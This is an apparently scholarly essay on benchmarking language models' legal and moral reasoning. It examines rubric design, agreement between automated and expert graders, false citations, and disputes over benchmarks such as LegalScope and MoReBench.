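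The models averaged 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases, but the marking schemes differ, so the similar averages don't mean that the two halves are equally hard. Models that did well on one half mostly did well on the other. The correlation between exam and case averages was 0.817 across the 28 models, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings.

One very weak model accounts for some of this correlation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.6 on exams and 31.6 on cases, far below the rest, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.72. That is still substantial, but models with similar exam results can still differ widely on cases. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 both scored 74.4 on exams, but on cases Grok 4.5 scored 81.7 and Grok 4.3 scored 71.5.

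### Arguing both sides

Han and colleagues call each pair of prompts a paired stance. Suppose a model has noticed that Chinese courts usually refuse requests for a new appraisal. On a test that asked only for the result, it could answer "refuse" every time and score well without knowing Article 40. It could probably also write a plausible argument in the court's favour. But knowing the usual outcome doesn't help when the model must argue for the plaintiff. It then has to work out what might be wrong with the court's reasoning, such as a condition the court overlooked or another reading of the rule. The court's decision determines only which side agrees with the court, and an answer can earn full marks for arguing either side.

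The model can argue for a conclusion without believing it, as the Talmud's judges did in arguing that a dead creeping creature is pure, but the model must understand the structure of the dispute.

The design works best if evaluators report the two sides separately. Han and colleagues give only combined averages, and their marking rules are quite forgiving of answers that take the wrong side. Such an answer gets 0 for constraint extraction and at most 2 for argument validity, but it can still get 4 for citation relevance, for a total of 6 out of 12, or 50 on the converted scale. A model that wrote a perfect defence of the court for every prompt, whichever side it was supposed to take, could therefore average 75, slightly more than the 73 of the typical model in the study. No real model writes perfect defences every time, but an average of 73 does not prove that a model can argue both sides.

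The paired stances and the three criteria come from an earlier benchmark based on American court opinions, which Simeng Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CourtReasoner*. Their models could search the web, and lawyers and paralegals marked the results out of 4. GPT-4o Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, did much worse when it had to argue for the side that lost:

| Criterion | Court's side | Losing side |
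|---|---|---|
| Citation relevance | 3.33 | 2.42 |
| Constraint extraction | 2.96 | 2.17 |
| Argument validity | 3.08 | 2.25 |

The losing side may have had less law in its favour. A model defending the court could also find the actual opinion online and borrow from it, while nobody had written an opinion for the other side. The sample may also be smaller than reported. According to the paper, the lawyers marked 50 answers for each side, but it reports that 17% of the losing-side answers got 0 for citation relevance and 25% got 4. Those percentages are impossible with 50 answers but possible with 12.

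To test whether models were copying, the team also deleted a fact and asked for a new argument that reached the court's result without it. A model that understood the case should do worse without a crucial fact than without a trivial one. GPT-4o's score for argument validity fell from 3.08 to 2.65 when the most important fact was missing and to 2.69 when the least important one was. Because the two drops were nearly equal, they probably came from something else that changed in these tests, such as the instruction not to reuse the court's method.

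In CourtReasoner, "constraint extraction" means identifying the conditions of the cited rule, which is part of legal reasoning, but in LegalScope it mostly means following the prompt. That could be why its average is the highest of the three, and it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model understands the law.

### Where the arguments fail

In all seven areas of law in LegalScope, models did worse at choosing relevant authorities than at building arguments. The two lawyers who checked a sample also marked citations about 5 points lower, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The task is artificially hard in one respect, because a practising lawyer would look up the article instead of reciting it from memory. Even so, a lawyer using such a model would have to check every citation.

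Han and colleagues found five recurring kinds of failure. The examples here all concern the malpractice case, and all except the third are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation mismatch | The authority is irrelevant, outdated or too broad. | The answer cites only a court's general duty to be fair. |
| Condition omission | The answer leaves out something the rule requires. | It says that courts may refuse a new appraisal but not when. |
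| Fact extrapolation | The answer adds facts that the prompt does not contain. | It describes how thorough the appraisal was. |
| Stance drift | The answer argues for the wrong side or changes sides. | It starts by defending the refusal and ends by recommending a new appraisal. |
| Conclusion jump | The answer goes from the rule to the result without using the facts. | It quotes Article 40 and announces that the refusal was lawful. |

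In the real example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B had to support the court. It wrote that a qualified institution had carried out the appraisal, reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records and the electrocardiograms, and analysed causation item by item. None of this was in the prompt. The grader gave the response 4 for citation relevance, 1 for constraint extraction and 3 for argument validity, or about 67 out of 100.

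That seems generous, because under Article 40 much depends on whether the appraisal had a sufficient basis and followed proper procedure, and the facts Qwen made up settle both questions in the court's favour. The issue, rule and conclusion were acceptable, but the application rested on evidence that did not exist. A grader who checked only the law and the logic would miss this, because the argument would be good if the facts were true. Graders also have to compare every factual claim with the prompt.

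### The law of an invented state

Seventeen of the American exam questions, all from California, are set in the fictional State of Columbia. Models have to apply the law in the prompt, even where it differs from real law. Suppose Columbia gave landlords ten days to account for a tenant's deposit. A model that applied California's actual 21-day limit would be wrong.

These questions are well suited to testing internal correctness. Nobody lives under Columbia's law or has any reason to be loyal to it, so a correct answer can only be a detached statement. A model also can't rely on what it remembers of real statutes, although it may have seen the published questions and answers during training.

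The 28 models averaged 64.3 on the Columbia questions, compared with 70.4 to 77.4 on the other American sources. The lower score may mean that models have trouble setting aside the law they know, but the evidence is weak because there are only 17 Columbia questions, and they may also differ from the others in length and format. An evaluator could test this explanation by writing each question twice, once with a rule that matches real law and once with a rule that contradicts it, and keeping everything else the same.

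### How far to trust the case scores

Han and colleagues had people mark some of the answers that the automated grader had marked. On 2,240 exam answers, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.910. Two practising Chinese lawyers independently marked 280 case answers, and their average scores correlated with the grader's at only 0.312. Grading a case answer means judging an argument that could take many forms, rather than mostly comparing an answer with the reference, as in the exam.

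Disagreement between the lawyers accounts for only part of the difference. Their quadratically weighted kappas were 0.68 for citation relevance and 0.56 for each of the other criteria. This statistic is never higher than the correlation between the same two sets of scores, so the lawyers' marks correlated at about 0.56 or better on every criterion. The grader evidently responded to different features of the answers than the lawyers did. The researchers also revised the rubric's rules for constraint extraction and rescored the answers but kept the lawyers' original marks, which may explain some of the mismatch.

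Averaging each model's scores raises the correlation to 0.703, because errors on single answers partly cancel out. The benchmark is therefore better for separating strong models from weak ones than for deciding which answer to trust. Even the model averages are uncertain, since the lawyers marked only ten prompts, with 28 answers to each.

The researchers also changed the case rubric twice, partly by comparing its results with the first lawyer's marks on 200 answers:

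| Rubric | Automated average | First lawyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict version | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final version | 71.3 | 75.5 |

The initial checklist came closest to the lawyer's average, but the researchers abandoned it because it gave high marks to fluent answers that missed important constraints. They were right not to choose a rubric by its average alone, since a useless grader that gave every answer 75.5 would match the lawyer's average exactly. But the table also shows that a score of 73 depends on the rubric used, because the strict version would have produced an average of 58.

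The choice of grader also affects the rankings. GPT-5.5 marked the cases, and a version of GPT-5.5 came first with 92.8. On the ten prompts that the lawyers marked, they gave that version 77.9 and ranked eight other models above it. On the same answers, the automated grader scored GPT-5.4 Mini 15 points higher than the lawyers did and Gemini 3 Flash 12 points lower. The grader may give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own model family, though ten prompts are too few to be sure.

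This also complicates the comparison with exams. Three Gemini Flash entries scored about 85 on exams, and the lawyers gave them similar scores on cases, between 81 and 85. Without the lawyers' scores, the entries' 73 on cases would look like a clear failure to carry exam skills over to real disputes.

### Predicting a court without reasoning like one

Many researchers avoid grading arguments by asking models to predict what a court decided. The decision is on record, so a program can check the prediction. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested whether correct predictions come with good reasoning.

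They collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. The court asks up to four questions in such cases:

1. Did the state interfere with someone's expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

GPT-5.4 received the facts and wrote an assessment and a prediction under three conditions: with no advice on method, with four steps written by a legal expert, and with a method it had drawn from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the assessments of 22 cases with the court's own reasoning and rated how comprehensive each step was, out of 5.

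| Method | Average rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.95 | 18 of 22 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 17 of 22 |
| Method from the official guide | 4.22 | 17 of 22 |
| Always predict a violation | no reasoning | 17 of 22 |

The expert's steps produced the best reasoning but no more correct predictions than a program that always answers "violation". Anyone who uses court outcomes as an answer key should therefore report what such a program would score. If 77% of the cases had the same outcome, always giving that answer would be 77% accurate.

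The expert's instructions, at least as printed, also get the legal test backwards. They tell the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary in a democratic society, and no violation if it was not. A model that reasoned well and followed this instruction would have got most of the cases wrong. GPT-5.4 got 17 right, so it apparently ignored the instruction, but its predictions under this method are hard to interpret.

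Comprehensiveness and correct prediction had a correlation of just 0.08 across all the rated assessments. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. The conclusion is sensible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because most ratings were close to the top of the scale and the students' agreement on them was barely above chance. Such ratings would probably not have correlated strongly with anything.

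In one case, Turkish prison staff withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had sent him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. Given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, but it moved on without reaching a firm conclusion. The court accepted that the interference had a legal basis because the parties did not dispute it. The model was not told that this point was undisputed, so its different answer here was not necessarily bad reasoning.

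The model's error on necessity was less excusable. The court accepted that printouts are riskier than published books because people can hide messages in them and staff can't check large numbers of pages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point, and the assessments the researchers examined got low marks for it. Grading with an outcome key would not distinguish the two problems, although only the second is a failure of reasoning.

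### When the better advocate wins

Court outcomes may also depend on how well each side argued. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied this effect in models that act as judges. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers had already disagreed about the answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner.

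The advocates were assigned to sides at random. If only the merits of a case mattered, each advocate should win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. It can range from 0 to 0.5, and it is 0.5 when one advocate always wins.

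Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A judge should be somewhat persuadable, because a judge who ignores the arguments is not giving the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered as well as style. They had a model argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin.

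Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, although the order should not matter. The highest rate came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which also had nearly the lowest persuadability. Low persuadability can result from random decisions as well as from independent judgment. A judge that tossed a coin would show no persuadability and would change its decision in about 50% of trials. An evaluator should therefore present each case to a model with the arguments in both orders before treating its decision as a judgment on the law.

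The study shows why a decided case is a risky answer key when the law is contested. If a model disagrees with the court, it may have misunderstood the law, or it may have read better arguments for the losing side than the court did. If it agrees, it may just have read a better brief for the winner. The study doesn't show that human judges are as easy to sway as models.

Judges can also disagree when they have heard the same arguments. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) attributes some of these disagreements to differing views on how much weight to give text, purpose, precedent and moral principle. If two of the five judges in the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer* had voted the other way, an outcome key would record the opposite answer for the same will and statute.

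The court's decision is still the right answer key for some questions. Once a court has ruled, its decision may bind lower courts, and a model that misreports it has made a mistake. But when the question is how the court should have ruled under the law as it stood beforehand, the key needs to cover the arguments on both sides. Lee, On and colleagues (2026) move toward this in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* by turning about 24,000 court judgments into trees that set out each party's arguments and the court's conclusions. A grader can use such a tree to check which arguments a model dealt with, as well as who it thought should win. The tree would still omit a sound argument that neither the parties nor the court considered, so an expert would have to decide whether to credit it.

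## When expert graders disagree

If a model makes a good argument that no court considered, experts may still give it very different marks. In a German experiment, *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), 23 people marked 15 beginners' law exams, and each exam received 15 or 16 marks. German law faculties mark from 0 to 18 points, and 4 is a pass. On average, an exam's highest and lowest marks were 6.47 points apart, and only 42% of marks were within a point of the exam's average. The gap between highest and lowest is partly due to the number of graders, since a group of 15 will usually include a harsh one and a generous one. If the marks followed a bell curve, two graders picked at random would still have differed by about two points.

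Towfigh (2016), in *Messgenauigkeit und Fairness*, describes two safeguards for law exams: an answer key and several graders who do not know each other's marks. Both are useful, but an evaluator cannot learn from either why the graders disagree, and the right response depends on the reason.

### A slip, an unclear rubric or a live dispute

| Cause | Sign in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A grader's slip | One grader is far from the others on a single answer, with no pattern elsewhere | Regrade the answer |
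| An unclear rubric | Graders split on one criterion across many answers, even within a school | Rewrite the criterion, then regrade |
| A live dispute within the tradition | Graders from the same school agree, and the schools differ on the same questions each time | Accept several answers and grade each by its own school |

Suppose two graders mark answers to the car dealer's question. If one overlooks a model's statement that the dealer is not the owner's proxy, she will correct the mistake when someone points it out. But if the rubric gives two points for "understanding ownership", one grader may insist on al-Ramli's condition while the other accepts any mention of owning the car, and they will keep disagreeing from one answer to the next.

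If the question about the man who sold his uncle's car names no school, a Hanafi grader will accept the answer that the uncle's consent makes the sale valid, and a Shafi'i grader will reject it. Rewording the rubric won't make them agree unless the new wording names a school.

A harsh grader gives lower marks whichever school an answer follows, while graders from two disagreeing schools each give the higher mark when an answer follows their own. Consistently lower marks therefore suggest harshness, though they can be mistaken for a dispute between schools.

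A single overall agreement figure can hide these patterns. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) covers three benchmarks in which, for every criterion, human graders lacked high consensus on more than a third of the items. An evaluator should therefore calculate agreement separately for each criterion and compare graders within a school before comparing the schools.

If the cause of a disagreement is still unclear, rewriting the rubric can help identify it. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) gave automated graders rubrics based on knowledge of the field. Agreement rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic subjects, where shared standards exist, but fell in more subjective fields. They interpret the fall as a sign of real differences in judgment. This is plausible, but a confusing new rubric would also lower agreement, so an evaluator should ask the graders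 to explain their marks before concluding that a dispute is real.

Detailed criteria may help human graders in law too. The survey *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) lists a weighted kappa of 0.49 for experts who marked Swiss exam answers against a professor's reference answer. It lists correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between experts for a set of Chinese legal tasks with about 12,500 expert-written criteria. The tasks and the statistics differ, so the criteria may explain only part of the gap.

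### How averaging hides a correct answer

Evaluators often average the scores when graders disagree. In one invented example, the question is about who inherits from a man survived only by his paternal grandfather and a full brother. It doesn't name a school of law, and each grader marks the answer out of 10 by the rules of her own school.

| Answer | Hanafi grader | Shafi'i grader | Average | Graded by its own school |
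|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the grandfather, with the Hanafi argument | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Half each, with the Shafi'i argument | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both men have some claim, but no shares given | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All to the brother | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two faultless answers score no higher on average than the vague one. Training a model on these averages would not reward a correct division over an evasive reply. Grading each answer by its own school fixes this, and the last answer still fails because it is wrong in both schools.

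Psychiatrists also disagreed when they graded model answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used the same eight-factor rubric to rate 360 model answers to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers instead of the graders. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum.

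The graders differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random slips cannot explain their disagreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. In interviews, they described different approaches to their work: putting safety first, keeping the user engaged, or adapting to the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such marks produces an arithmetic compromise that erases the philosophies behind them. With only three graders, it is hard to separate a clinical philosophy from one person's habits, and people asked to justify their marks may come up with a principle afterwards. Still, an evaluator who saw only the averages would have missed the disagreement.

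### Japanese bar essays with one grader per subject

An evaluator can measure disagreement only if at least two people mark the same answer. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law-faculty experts mark essays by three older models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) on 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each question sets out a long story and asks for a reasoned legal answer. One question from an earlier exam asks whether a seller of matsutake mushrooms can claim the price.

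Each model answered every question three times: with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with those samples plus the relevant statutes. That produced 189 essays. Seven experts marked them out of 100 for identifying the issues, applying the law to the facts and arguing clearly. The average was 25.6, and a score below 25 is an automatic failure in the real exam. The experts rated 162 essays poor, 17 adequate, 10 good and none excellent.

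Each expert marked a different subject, so there are no agreement figures and some of the results are impossible to interpret. For example, across all models and prompts, constitutional law essays averaged about 37 and civil law essays about 9. The models may have been much worse at civil law, or the civil law expert may have been much stricter. Comparisons between models are safer, since every expert marked essays from all three models.

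A law graduate then checked each law and precedent that the essays mentioned:

| Model | Score, question alone | Score, with samples and statutes | False citations, question alone | False citations, with samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 34.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 37.1 | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 17.6 | 11.7% | 10.2% |

False citations include sources that do not exist and quotations that contradict the real text. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 67% were false, compared with 15% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. Given only the question, o3 had the highest score and the highest rate of false citations.

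The graduate found 539 false citations in o3's 63 essays, but only seven of the experts' comments mentioned invented sources in o3's essays. Comments were optional, so the experts may have noticed more than they wrote down. Still, someone marking a long essay for overall quality seems unlikely to look up every case. An evaluator could have a separate checker do this, who would need access to the sources more than years of practice.

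Extra material did not eliminate the experts' complaints that the models applied the law to the facts poorly. These complaints appeared in 36% of commented essays written from the question alone and 28% of those written with samples and statutes. Complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% when the models had only the samples to 17% when they also had the statutes.

### Where the human-rights experts differed

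Lawyers may also disagree about what counts as a reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that had influenced each prediction. These "rationales" are pieces of the case file, not arguments the model wrote.

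In the main study, a lawyer (Expert A) highlighted the passages that supported a violation in the facts of ten cases where the court had found one. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to private and family life. A second lawyer (Expert B) read Expert A's passages and those from each technique without the surrounding text. For each set, Expert B judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Expert B answered no to both questions for ISR's passages in nine of the ten cases and for MaRC's in seven.

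Many of the extracts were scraps such as "non-enforcement (section 74)", while Expert A had chosen whole paragraphs or long parts of them. Such scraps were evidently not enough for a lawyer, yet MaRC did well on an automatic test of whether its passages were enough for the model to repeat its prediction, scoring 0.61 against 0.25 for random passages.

The disagreement in the paper's title is between lawyers and the techniques. Only Expert B judged the passages in the main study, so it doesn't measure how far lawyers disagree with one another. Lawyers did disagree during preparation, when four legal experts marked twelve pilot decisions in stages, starting with three. After each stage they met, discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, for example by defining more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. One would treat an unclear rubric the same way. The process worked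 at least well enough for the experts to agree on categories.

In training, the experts then marked individual passages from five cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's. The majority judged only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 to be supportive. If each expert used that label about as often as the majority did, any two of them agreed on roughly 96% of passages from either technique. ISR's alpha is lower mainly because a larger share of its passages were judged useless, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The team dropped this part of the evaluation because single passages gave so little information about a case.

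Namazov and colleagues also found a fault in a 2019 dataset that comparing graders would not have exposed. Other researchers had labelled 5,263 of its cases as having no violation, but the court had examined the complaint and found no violation in only 1,143 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court never decided whether a violation had occurred.

### Moral reasoning without a named theory

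A faulty rubric can also make good answers look bad. This problem is at issue in a dispute over *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas the model gives advice, and in others it has to act on its own.

In one dilemma, the leader of a climbing team in the Himalayas must decide whether to push on or turn back. The team has a last chance to collect medical data, but Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness.

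The team behind the benchmark recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. A second expert reviewed each rubric. Every criterion has a weight, from +3 for something a good answer must include to −3 for a severe error. An answer earns a criterion's weight by meeting it if it is positive and by avoiding it if it is negative:

score = 100 × weight earned / total weight, ignoring minus signs

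In the climbing case, an answer earns 3 points for stating a clear conclusion and 3 for not claiming that one option is universally correct. If the only other criterion gave 2 points for considering the team's grant, an answer that met the first two but ignored the grant would score 100 × 6/8 = 75.

Two experts who marked the same answers reached a kappa of 0.75, so they mostly agreed on whether an answer met a criterion. Their agreement does not show that the criteria were right. For instance, the climbing rubric gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the *strongest* climber, but the dilemma describes him as the most reliable, so an answer that followed the story closely could lose marks.

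An automated grader scored 14 models on half of the dilemmas. It mainly graded their thinking traces, which are the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, or summaries of those traces when the developer hides the originals. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Scores in the other three categories were between 50% and 54%. The harm score is less impressive than it looks, because a blank response would satisfy any criterion that only forbids something.

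The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one side. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The similar scores are reassuring, but 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

Some disputes never reached the rubrics, because the experts had to keep the rubrics neutral between moral theories and the reviewers had to remove criteria that a substantial share of moral philosophers would reject. This avoids penalising a Kantian answer for not being utilitarian, but it leaves the grader without a standard for how moral considerations should combine. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) similarly argues that a grader may not be able to tell from a low score whether a model misunderstood a norm or misapplied it, and that a model may earn marks by listing considerations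 that play no part in its reasoning.

### Moral reasoning under five named theories

The companion set, MoReBench-Theory, is closer to a test of whether a model reasons correctly within a theory. It has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Each prompt names and defines the theory to use. Experts wrote the grading criteria by that theory's standards alone, so a grader who thinks Kant was wrong can still use a Kantian rubric.

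| Theory | Question it asks about an action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone consistently act on this principle? | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | Does it produce the best overall balance of good over bad? | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | Would self-interested bargainers agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 |
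| Scanlonian contractualism | Could anyone reasonably reject the principle behind it? | 41.3 to 72.0, depending on the model |

Models differed more on some theories than on others. On virtue ethics, Qwen3 235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. The researchers suggest that models do best with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them so often, or because of how developers train models. A simpler explanation is that some of the rubrics are harder. Each theory has its own dilemmas and criteria, so a low score on virtue ethics could mean that the model is weak in virtue ethics or that the questions are demanding.

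Scanlon's and Gauthier's contract theories would make a good test of whether a model can keep similar theories apart. Suppose a policy badly harms people who are too ill to offer anyone else a benefit. On Scanlon's theory, their complaint could be enough to reject the policy. Gauthier's bargainers care only about their own gains, so they may have no reason to protect people with nothing to offer. An answer that gave these people equal protection under both theories would sound humane but would probably misstate Gauthier's theory.

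The definitions need checking too. The definition for Bentham allows a model to measure well-being by happiness, satisfied preferences or other benefits, but Bentham measured it by pleasure and pain. A grader who knew his work might reject an answer that the definition permits. The evaluator would have to decide whether the test is about Bentham or about utilitarians in general, and reword the prompt to match.

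### Were the models bad, or the rubrics?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the main benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They scored answers from 13 models with the original rubrics, and the average was 70.9. They give three arguments that the rubrics are part of the reason the average wasn't higher.

The researchers first had three leading models do the experts' task of writing rubrics for 100 dilemmas. An automated grader then checked whether each human criterion matched one in the model's rubric. The models' rubrics covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the human criteria by weight, whereas the models scored 68 to 72 when they wrote ordinary answers to the same dilemmas. A model may therefore identify a consideration as important when writing a rubric but leave it out of its answer.

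Second, the models' rubrics contained many points that the experts had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the human ones.

Their third argument concerns the benchmark's instruction to experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and rewrote those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44.0% of the criteria, and the 13 models' average then rose by 18.4 points, to 89.3.

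One original criterion, about a patient reluctant to take medication, rewarded an answer for saying that ignoring a therapist's advice might become a bad habit. A thoughtful answer could easily leave that out. The new version only requires the answer to discuss the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

The essays from the benchmark's own test for bias support their complaint. The experts who wrote them had about 500 words and instructions to reason like trained philosophers, yet the best essays averaged only 0.53 and 0.55. The published formula doesn't make clear whether that scale starts at 0 or at −1, so the essays earned either a little over half of the available weight or about 77% of it. Either way, skilled philosophers missed a good deal of what other philosophers had put in the rubrics, so a model with a similar score isn't necessarily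 a poor reasoner.

### Weak spots in the re-analysis

The small models' scores make the first result much less convincing. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, captured 85.7%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally. But the automated grader may have counted matches too easily, since it only had to find one item in a long list that made the same point. Another of their measures, based on similarity of wording, found a close match for just 53.5% of the human concepts. That measure misses paraphrases, so the true share is probably somewhere between the two measures' results.

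A control like the one with swapped birthdays would help. If the grader still found most of the human criteria in a rubric for a different dilemma, the high capture rates would mean very little.

Counting extra points favours longer lists. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote 3,619 criteria and the experts wrote 2,264. Nearly half of the points found only in the models' lists were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The experts had slightly more points of their own about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. In a case about whether to write an article on a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct, only the experts noted that the other members may be blameless. That is a better moral point than "the facts are incomplete", which fits almost any dilemma.

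As for the rewriting, the new criteria seem to be too easy. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models separately on the criteria that had changed and those that had not:

| Criteria | Stronger models, before | Stronger models, after | Small models, before | Small models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 58.5 | 96.3 | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Unchanged | 87.0 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 85.0 |

Models scored more than nine points higher on the rewritten criteria than on the unchanged ones, which had already passed. If rewriting had only brought the faulty criteria into line with the rule, we would expect the two sets to be about equally hard. This excess is about a quarter of the improvement on the rewritten criteria, so on a rough estimate, about 14 of the 18.4 points could be a fair correction.

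The rewritten benchmark also barely distinguishes between models. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model scored 89.54 and its 397-billion-parameter model 89.57. The two may be equally good at basic moral analysis, but a rubric that nearly every model passes would also produce such close scores. The benchmark's developers had asked experts to write poor, average and good essays, and reported that the original rubrics could distinguish between them. Scoring the same essays with the new rubrics would show whether that is still true.

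Models made most of these judgments. GPT-5.4 wrote rubrics, answered dilemmas, matched the human criteria with the models' and decided which human criteria broke the rule. Zhu and Lazar tried three models for that last task, and GPT-5.4 was the strictest. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, it failed 48% of the human criteria, while Kimi K2.5 failed 30%. All three failed the same 23.8%, about half the headline figure. All three failed only 5.8% of the criteria that models had written.

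That gap between humans and models is large, but three models agreeing is weaker evidence than three independent experts agreeing. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), a model that compared pairs of replies to hate speech had an average kappa of 0.390 with other models and 0.107 with experts. *LitReview Arena* (2026) attributes similar results to preferences that models share, perhaps for fluent and tidy writing. Zhu and Lazar's judges may also have preferred criteria worded the way models word them. Philosophers could test this by marking a sample of the original and rewritten criteria without knowing which is which.

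A general criterion isn't always better. In a case about retracting a scientific paper, one human criterion required an answer to consider the legal risks and explain how they affect its reasoning. The matching criterion from a model only required the answer to acknowledge the risks. The human criterion is harder because it tests whether the answer uses the risks in its argument. It would be clearer if split into two criteria, but worse without the requirement to explain how the risks affect the reasoning.

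The problem would be more serious in a tradition with firm rules. A good criterion for the car dealer's question is that the seller must own the goods or act as the owner's proxy. If someone rewrote it as "discusses the importance of ownership", more answers would pass, including one that tells the dealer to go ahead. A question about Shafi'i law may allow only one good line of argument, whereas moral dilemmas often allow several. When there is only one, the rubric should require it.

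Zhu and Lazar are probably right that scores of about 70 gave little evidence of how well models reason morally. Their own score of 89 also gives little evidence of this, and they accept that rubrics of this kind cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

### Insiders, outsiders or both

The people who write or revise a rubric affect the scores as much as the people who apply it, so an evaluator has to choose both carefully. Insiders know which authorities matter and which arguments their tradition has already rejected. The IslamicLegalBench key, written by a single expert, left out one of Abu Hanifa's conditions for *salam*, an omission that a Hanafi jurist would probably have noticed.

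But an insider can miss a gap in an answer because she fills it from her own knowledge. Namazov and colleagues told their experts to take the extracted passages at face value and, with a few exceptions, not to infer anything beyond them. Insiders may also treat their own school's view as the only correct one, as the psychiatrists perhaps did, or mark down an accurate answer because it does not sound devout.

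A trained outsider is more likely to notice a missing step, since she cannot supply it herself. She also has less reason to favour one school. Her main weakness is that she depends on the key. She may accept an invented authority with a convincing name, or mark an answer down for omitting something that every member of the tradition takes for granted. Like the European who pressed the Azande about inherited witchcraft, she may demand a conclusion that members have no interest in drawing.

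For most tests, it makes sense to use both insiders and an outsider. Two insiders from each relevant school can mark the answers separately, so that the evaluator can see whether graders disagree within a school or between schools. An outsider can then check the citations and whether each conclusion follows from what the model wrote. The graders should discuss their differences only after recording their marks. LegalScope's check used two lawyers, so it could show that they disagreed but not whether a third would have sided with either.

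The questions should also be narrow. Lee and colleagues divided seven Korean lawyers into two groups that marked the same model answers and could not communicate. For each of 300 legal issues, the lawyers decided whether the answer had covered it and reached the right conclusion, rather than giving an overall grade. They did not know how the researchers would turn their decisions into a score. When two groups disagree on a narrow question, it is fairly easy to find the sentence they read differently.

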